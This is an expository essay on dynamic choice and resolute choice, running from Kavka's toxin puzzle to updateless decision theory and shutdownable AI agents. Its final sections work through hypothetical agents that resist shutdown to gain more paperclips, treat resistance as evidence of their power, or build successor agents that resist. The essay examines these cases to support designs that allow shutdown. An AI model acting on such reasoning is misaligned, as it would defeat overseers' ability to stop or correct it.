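In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a thought experiment that is a harder test of resoluteness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) quotes his description. A billionaire offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. They will receive the money hours before the time to drink, and can keep it even if they don't drink. They may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

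Most people would happily drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by the afternoon drinking would only make them ill, and anyone who foresees this at midnight will find it hard to intend to drink. Sophisticated choosers predict that they will not drink, so they cannot intend to, and they do not get the money.

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier hold that a rational person can win the money and, having formed the intention to drink, should drink. They consider an action rational if it follows from the best way of deliberating, even if another action would serve the person better at that moment. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, explains Gauthier's version with an example from David Hume. Two farmers would each do better if they helped each other with the harvest than if they worked alone. But once the first farmer's crop is in, that farmer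 gains nothing by returning the favour. The second farmer foresees this and refuses to help, so they both work alone.

Gauthier proposes that people keep an assurance if keeping it leaves them better off than if they had never given it. The first farmer can then sincerely promise to help, and both farmers gain. Under the same rule, the person with the vial should drink, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither.

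Many philosophers find this conclusion absurd and count it against the theory. Michael Bratman agrees with Gauthier that people should sometimes stick to a plan against their current preferences, but his condition is narrower: they should consider how they will feel when the plan is finished, and generally avoid changes they will regret. This supports resisting temptation, since people who give in tend to regret it later. It doesn't support drinking the toxin, because someone who already has the million and leaves the vial alone has nothing to regret. It also doesn't settle the stingy game, because how people look back on the gamble will depend largely on whether they won.

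The toxin case is also unusual because the billionaire rewards the intention, not the act. Verbeek points out that being resolute is therefore profitable here apart from any good plans it leads to. A critic can reply that benefiting from a belief does not make it true, and that the same goes for the claim that resoluteness is rational. In the stingy game nobody rewards the intention, and the 10 per cent chance of €5m comes from actually gambling. One can therefore consistently refuse to drink the toxin and still agree with McClennen about risk.

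### Gustafsson's dilemma

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice cannot protect people from his money pumps. When the resolute chooser reaches the node, they either prefer the €1m or do not.

If they still prefer the €1m, they gamble against their own preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because a person's preferences between outcomes should already reflect everything they care about, including the value of keeping a plan. Gauthier argues that the plan leaves them better off than they would have been without it. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but no longer applies at the node. The person is now choosing between the gamble and €1m, and they prefer the €1m. What they would have had without a plan is not one of the options.

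If they no longer prefer the €1m, they have changed their preferences. Rabinowicz reads McClennen's book this way, so that adopting a plan changes what the person later values. Bratman has also moved towards this view and now suggests that a plan can put rational pressure on people to change their preferences. But if people must give up certain preferences to avoid losing money, Gustafsson is right that those preferences are irrational.

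It does not help to suppose that adopting the plan makes the person unable to take the €1m. Gustafsson says that this would be a further option at the start, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, and the original tree does not contain it. Rabinowicz agrees that resolute choosers can still deviate, so he thinks their resoluteness leaves the decision problem unchanged.

Elliott Thornley raised Gustafsson's dilemma again in 2026, commenting on *On The Independence Axiom*, a post on the forum LessWrong that argues for dropping the axiom and defends resolute choice. He objected that the post did not deal with the dilemma. The first version of the post described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps. Thornley pointed out that they can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, and the post's author added a correction.

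The author replied with an example from ergodicity economics, an approach that judges repeated gambles by how fast one person's wealth grows in the long run. Suppose a fair coin adds 50 per cent to a stake or takes away 40 per cent. On average each toss adds 5 per cent, but a win and a loss multiply the stake by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. People who bet everything on every toss will almost certainly be ruined in the end. If they stake a quarter of their wealth each time, a win and a loss multiply their wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so it slowly grows. According to the author, someone who wants the highest long-run growth has this preference at every node, so they neither act against it nor change it.

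Other commenters doubted that this person is resolute in any interesting sense. In the coin example, they choose exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility of wealth would, and such a person satisfies independence. The author answered that the logarithm is right only when gains compound. When gains simply add up, the theory ranks gambles by average money, so the ranking of two gambles can depend on what else is in the package. Even if that is true, the example does not resolve the dilemma. One commenter asked for a case in which the person keeps to the plan even though they would leave it if they considered the choice afresh, and the repeated coin toss is not such a case.

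People with Allais's preferences have a better reply. They need not change their minds about any of the four original lotteries. In the stingy game they come to prefer the gamble at the node, while still preferring the €1m in a one-off choice. They have abandoned a preference only if the two choices are the same, which separability implies and McClennen denies. The dilemma is therefore an objection to people who override their preferences, but it cannot by itself refute people whose preferences depend on the whole tree.

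Gustafsson needs a further claim against them, that it is irrational to care about a plan or a missed opportunity for its own sake once it is in the past. He accepts that the mother in Machina's example may refuse to toss again, but only because fairness is part of the outcome. The mother can give fairness as her reason, and the person who minimises regret can give the bet they turned down, but it is harder to say what reason the gambler in the stingy game has. Gambling seemed reasonable at the outset because they would probably get nothing anyway. That is no longer true at the node, so they need some other reason to risk a certain million.

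Another commenter on the post objected that resolute choice requires a special time at which a person fixes their strategy. The first node of a diagram provides one, but life has no equivalent. Someone who first thinks about the stingy game a minute before the announcement will plan to gamble, while someone who first thinks about it a minute afterwards will plan to take the €1m. It seems odd that the choice should depend so much on when they started thinking. A preference for taking the whole tree into account avoids this problem but raises the question of how many of a person's past risks should count.

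### When tastes change

In the stingy game, the person learns which risks are over, but what they want from the game as a whole need not change. In cases of temptation, their tastes change. Thoma gives the example of a person on a coffee break who wants to watch one episode of a television series and then go back to work. After the first episode they want to watch another, and later they wish they had stopped at one. A sophisticated chooser who foresees this watches nothing, even though at every moment they would rather watch one episode than none.

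Gauthier judges a way of deliberating by how well it serves a person's preferences. Thoma objects that the best way changes when the preferences do. Before the break, the best policy is to stop after one episode, but after the first episode, the person's current preferences are best served by watching the second. Gauthier also noticed that people who are tempted now usually still want to resist similar temptations in future. But they would most like to make an exception today and resist on all other days.

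McClennen instead treats a person's earlier and later selves as partners who both gain from cooperation. The tempted self is better off than if the person had watched nothing, so it should do its part by stopping. Thoma tests this idea on the two farmers. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. It is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested half the field unasked. The farmer may owe thanks but has made no promise. If the selves are one person, that person has changed their mind, like a neighbour who no longer wants the help a farmer promised. The farmer then has no reason to turn up.

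Thoma suggests that many tempted people are confused about what they want. If they care about finishing their work all along, and the wish for a second episode misrepresents that aim, then stopping is rational for the ordinary reason that it gets them what they want, and they don't need a theory of resolute choice. If what they care about has really changed, the arguments for resoluteness fail. Thoma allows one exception, where a person's deeper aims may permit either ranking of the episodes. Sticking to one ranking then keeps them from ending up with no television at all, which is worse on both rankings.

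Resoluteness is therefore easier to defend when the only change is that a risk has been resolved, because one stable set of preferences can support both the plan and the later choice. A present-biased person lacks such stable preferences, and the branches they did not reach give them no reason to wait for a larger reward. But the person who watched too much television will soon regret not stopping, while someone who took a certain million may never regret it. Bratman's condition thus helps most in cases of temptation, where Gauthier's and McClennen's arguments are weakest.

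Verbeek concludes that no single way of choosing suits every change of preference. Someone who wants to try an addictive drug once, but expects to be unable to stop, should be sophisticated and stay away from it. A boy who dislikes girls and expects to like them in a few years could avoid this by going to an all-male military school, but he should instead let his plan lapse when his tastes change.

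### Temptation without resolve

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argued in 2012 that people can often deal with temptation without resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses their view alongside a puzzle by Warren Quinn. In the puzzle, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings, so each step looks worth taking, yet the highest settings are so painful that he would give up any fortune to escape them.

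Bratman advises the man to plan to stop at some setting and then keep to the plan, because if he keeps adjusting the plan he will end up somewhere he regrets. Tenenbaum and Raffman think this is more than he needs to do. His goal of avoiding severe pain is vague, because no single step defeats it. Writing a book is similar, since no single hour away from the desk prevents the author from finishing, but too many will. A person with such a goal must pass up what would be best at the moment often enough to achieve the goal, but need not do so on any particular occasion or at a point chosen in advance. Someone surfing the web instead of writing a memo just has to stop in time to write it.

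This is a convincing account of projects made up of many small choices, where a person can give in today and make up for it tomorrow. It does not help when one choice decides the outcome, as in the stingy game and the toxin puzzle, nor does it help the person on the coffee break if a second episode is enough to leave the work undone.

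## Precommitment and time-consistent decision theory for AI agents

The designers of an AI agent can choose how it weighs the future, while people cannot choose how they discount the future or react to risk and have to work around these tendencies. Ulysses could only restrain his later self, but an agent that can edit its own program, or pick the program that replaces it, can change what its later self will choose to do. It has a reason to do so if it foresees that it will abandon its plan.

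### Discounting in learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and usually gives later rewards less weight. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) let the agent use a different list of weights at each age. They proved that it keeps its plans in every environment if and only if each later list is a multiple of the first over the dates that remain. This is the discrete-time version of Tyson's condition for people.

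| Scheme | Weight at time k on a reward at time t | Keeps its plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric (exponential) | γ^t | yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 before a set date, 0 from then on | yes |
| Constant horizon | 1 for the next H steps, 0 after that | no |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | no |

An agent with a constant planning horizon can keep changing its plan because the horizon moves forward with each step, whereas a fixed lifetime ends on the same date throughout. Suppose an agent cares only about the current step and the next one. It can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At the first step, it plans to wait and collect 2/3. At the second step, the 3/4 is within its horizon, so it waits again. It repeats this at every step and never collects the reward. An exponential discounter with γ =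 0.9 plans from the start to collect 3/4 at the third step, and it follows that plan.

Lattimore and Hutter also consider a sophisticated agent, which treats its future selves as opponents in a game. In this example the game has two stable solutions: the agent is willing to collect either at odd steps or at even steps. The first self prefers the even-step solution, which yields 2/3. In general, such solutions can differ in value, and nothing determines which one the selves will play. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use time-consistent weights from the start. Small departures from such weights, such as rounding errors, do little harm.

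Designers can also keep hyperbolic weights and remove the inconsistency by measuring every delay from the start of the task rather than from the present. This in effect makes the agent a resolute chooser. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) compared the two methods on 50 Atari games. The agent that measured delays from the start did better in 39, with a mean improvement of 40 per cent and a median of 18 per cent. It kept a considerable advantage when the other agent could also see how much time had passed.

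Consistency may not be the whole explanation, though, because extra patience could raise scores by itself. On one of their hyperbolic curves, a reward loses half its weight over the first step of delay but only an eleventh of what remains over the tenth. An agent that measures delays from the start of the game therefore grows more patient as it plays, while one that measures them from the current step stays as impatient as it was at the start.

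### Agents that choose their successors

Suppose an AI agent with Allais's preferences plays the stingy game and foresees that it would abandon its plan to gamble. If it can edit its own program at no cost, it will make itself gamble, and so get the same result as a resolute chooser without needing resolve. Gustafsson objected that the original decision tree does not include this option, but an agent with access to its own program always has it.

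An agent like this may not keep its present way of choosing for long. Which agents would have no reason to change? The post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* proves a theorem about this. It imagines the agent as the retiring leader of an organisation, who must appoint a successor without knowing which situation the successor will face. There are two axioms:

- **Consequentialism.** The agent's choice depends only on the ordered list of lotteries that its actions lead to. Almost any rule qualifies, including always taking the first action on the list.
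- **Reflective stability.** If some candidate would bring about the same lotteries as the leader in every situation, the leader's choice must give the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate.

An agent that satisfies the first axiom satisfies the second exactly when it maximises expected utility.

The stingy game shows how the axioms work. One candidate would take the €1m if it reached the choice, as the leader would, and the other would gamble. A leader with Allais's preferences prefers the gamble before the announcement, so it appoints the second candidate and replaces itself with an agent that behaves differently.

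The general proof is geometric. With three possible outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle. The post compares pairs of succession problems that look identical to the leader, and shows that if an alternative lies in one direction from the leader's choice in one situation, no alternative can lie in the opposite direction in any other situation. So all the rejected alternatives lie on or to one side of a line through the chosen point. The direction perpendicular to this line gives the utility of each outcome, and further utility functions break any ties.

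Hammond reached a similar result by assuming separability. The post's first axiom includes separability because it makes past branches irrelevant. The second axiom adds a practical motivation, since an agent that violates it will replace itself when it gets the chance. The theorem also does not assume continuity, so the person in Hammond's example, who always minimises the chance of the worst outcome, counts as an expected utility maximiser in the post.

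The theorem does not show that unstable agents turn into expected utility maximisers. A leader with Allais's preferences could appoint a successor that gambles in this game but whose other preferences are equally unusual. The theorem also does not apply to resolute agents, because their choices depend on their earlier plans, which violates the first axiom. Its author concedes that agents rarely choose successors, but hopes to extend the result to ordinary thinking, since forming a plan is a little like choosing who will act on it.

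### Parfit's hitchhiker

The theorem also assumes that the situation a successor faces does not depend on whom the leader appoints. This assumption fails when somebody predicts what the successor will do. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is stranded in a desert without cash. A driver who is good at predicting behaviour will take the agent to town for $100, but only if the driver predicts that it will pay. The agent can pay only on arrival, and by then it gains nothing by paying.

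Suppose an agent values rescue at $1,000,000 and may be able to precommit for $10, for example by setting up a payment it cannot cancel. An agent that follows updateless decision theory does not need to precommit this way. It chooses a policy for all possible observations from the standpoint it had before making any of them, then follows it.

| Agent | In town | Value if the driver is always right | Expected value if the driver is right 90% of the time |
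|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses afresh | keeps the $100 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Precommits for $10 | pays | $999,890 | $899,900 |
| Updateless | pays | $999,900 | $899,910 |

If the driver predicts correctly with probability p and rescue is worth V, a policy of paying has an expected value of p × (V − 100) and a policy of refusing has an expected value of (1 − p) × V. Paying is better when p is greater than V/(2V − 100), which here is just above one half.

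Besides the $10 fee, precommitting differs from being updateless in its timing. Suppose the driver made the prediction yesterday by studying a copy of the agent's program. An agent that edits itself today cannot influence that prediction, so if it chooses afresh, it has no reason to make the edit. An updateless agent doesn't need the edit, because the program the driver studied was already one that pays.

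Critics of resolute choice can object, as they do about the toxin puzzle, that benefiting from a disposition does not make it rational to act on it. Whether or not the objection is correct, a designer who expects an agent to deal with good predictors has a reason to build one that follows through on its plans.

### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker gets a rescue for the $100, but in counterfactual mugging, an agent who pays gets nothing in return. An accurate and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

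Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. After heads, an agent that decides again refuses, because the $1,000 is now out of reach, while an updateless agent pays.

The agent that refuses is dynamically inconsistent even though it maximises expected utility at every moment. This doesn't contradict Hammond's result, which applies to ordinary decision trees, where the outcomes on one branch don't depend on what the agent would do on another. When outcomes depend on predictions of the agent's choices, maximising expected utility no longer guarantees that the agent will keep its plans.

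Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, accepts the calculation but doubts that it gives capable agents a general method. An agent must still decide when to fix its policy and which beliefs to base it on. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π and asks for the $100 if the digit is even. An agent that has not worked out the digit assigns equal probability to even and odd, and adopts a policy of paying. An agent that already knew the digit was even when it first considered the game would refuse. Resolute choice has a similar problem, since a person's plan for the stingy game depends on when they first think about it.

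Fixing the policy early means relying on beliefs that may be badly wrong. Soto's main example is Chicken, a game in which each of two agents can be aggressive or give way. Suppose that if only one is aggressive, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way they get 5 each, and if both are aggressive they lose 100 each. An agent that is 98 per cent sure the other will give way expects 7.8 from aggression and 4.9 from giving way, so it commits to aggression before finding out more. If the other agent reasons the same way, both lose 100. Waiting to see what the other does would avoid the conflict, but an opponent who expects this can commit first and take the 10.

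An updateless agent need not avoid information, because its policy can specify different actions for different discoveries, including the discovery that the opponent has already committed. But its early beliefs determine which discoveries its actions should depend on, and agents with different early beliefs may adopt conflicting policies. Soto describes a range of partly updateless theories, which take some kinds of information into account but not others. He thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that most superintelligent systems will converge on the same one.

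### Must capable AI maximise expected utility?

Some writers on AI risk argue that a sufficiently capable agent will maximise expected utility because any other agent is exploitable. They often add that such an agent will probably seek power and resist shutdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argues for expected utility in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

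In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No consistent exchange rate between apples and oranges explains all three trades. Yudkowsky argues that many theorems have this form, and that an agent that never wastes anything it values must act as if it had consistent utilities and probabilities. He grants that perfect coherence is usually too hard to compute, but suggests that people may be unable to spot the lapses of a very powerful AI.

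In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) replies that none of the theorems usually cited shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem proves that an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, but it does not prove that violating them leaves the agent worse off. Dutch book arguments, in which a bettor accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money, restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern wasteful policies, but it assumes complete preferences.

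Thornley challenges the completeness axiom. In Gustafsson's example, a traveller cannot rank a trip to Austin against a trip to Boston, whether the Boston trip is free or costs a dollar. The traveller could swap the free Boston trip for Austin, and then swap Austin for the Boston trip that costs a dollar. Neither swap goes against a preference, but together they leave the traveller a dollar worse off.

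Thornley's solution is never to take an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. A traveller who has given up the free Boston trip can keep Austin but must not pay a dollar for Boston. The rule would also have stopped Alice after her second trade, when she had two apples and two oranges, because the next trade would have given her five apples and an orange, which is worse than what she had at the start.

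If an agent's preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the rule never requires it to act against a preference. Suppose it turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A. Choosing C would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then both would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down A to reach them. The agent therefore neither overrides a preference nor has to change one, so it avoids Gustafsson's dilemma about resolute choosers, which Thornley has himself pressed against others.

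The claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited is therefore too strong. Designers and training may well remove habits that waste resources, but an agent can avoid waste by remembering what it turned down, without completing its preferences. The argument is stronger against an agent with Allais's preferences that chooses afresh at each node, though even that agent could stop losing money by becoming resolute, which means sticking to its original plan.

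### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, uses incomplete preferences to design agents that do not resist shutdown. An agent with complete preferences could be indifferent between a short run of operation and a long one only if it valued them exactly equally. Improving the long run even slightly would then give it a reason to resist shutdown, and improving the short run would give it a reason to seek shutdown. An agent with incomplete preferences can still lack a preference between the two runs after such improvements. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, however good or bad the runs are.

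Suppose such an agent cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer run much more likely:

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases, so it allows shutdown. Thornley compares the agent to a customer who likes every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally and so would not pay a dollar to bias the spin.

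The agent can still invest for the future. Under further conditions, it adds up its expected utility for each possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or $3 one step later if it is still running. Adding the payoff if it stops before the later step to the payoff if it keeps running, taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits.

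Agents with incomplete preferences might fill in the gaps to protect themselves from money pumps, which would make the proposal fail. Thornley answers that an agent can protect itself by being resolute. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but an engineer only needs to be able to train an agent to do it. Thornley also expects that the gaps won't show in the agent's behavior once it is in use, because a competent agent will assign some probability to every possible length of run whatever it does, and so will only face choices on which it has preferences.

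The agent may still resist if it takes successful resistance as evidence of its power. Suppose it expects ten paperclips from a long run after resisting, instead of two. Resisting then scores 0 + 10, against 1 + 3 for allowing shutdown. Thornley thinks such cases will be rare. He also points out that surviving after very little resistance would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting. The agent might also build new agents that resist shutdown. Exact copies would share its preferences, and Thornley expects that overseers can watch for the creation of different agents more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

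In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents and language models in this way by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. In small grid worlds where agents collect coins, the agents chose each run length almost equally often and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this wastes opportunities. In one of these worlds, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five and puts more coins within reach, but the trained agent picks between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer game offers. Thorstad compares it to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be richer if they had not paid. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers this kind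 of objection by saying that the tax dodger prefers freedom to jail, whereas the agent has no preference between a long run and a short one.

That makes the agent's choices coherent, but the user still loses the coins. Thorstad doubts that the loss is necessary, because an agent that cares about people's preferences could treat a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would do harm. Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where training has failed to produce such an agent.
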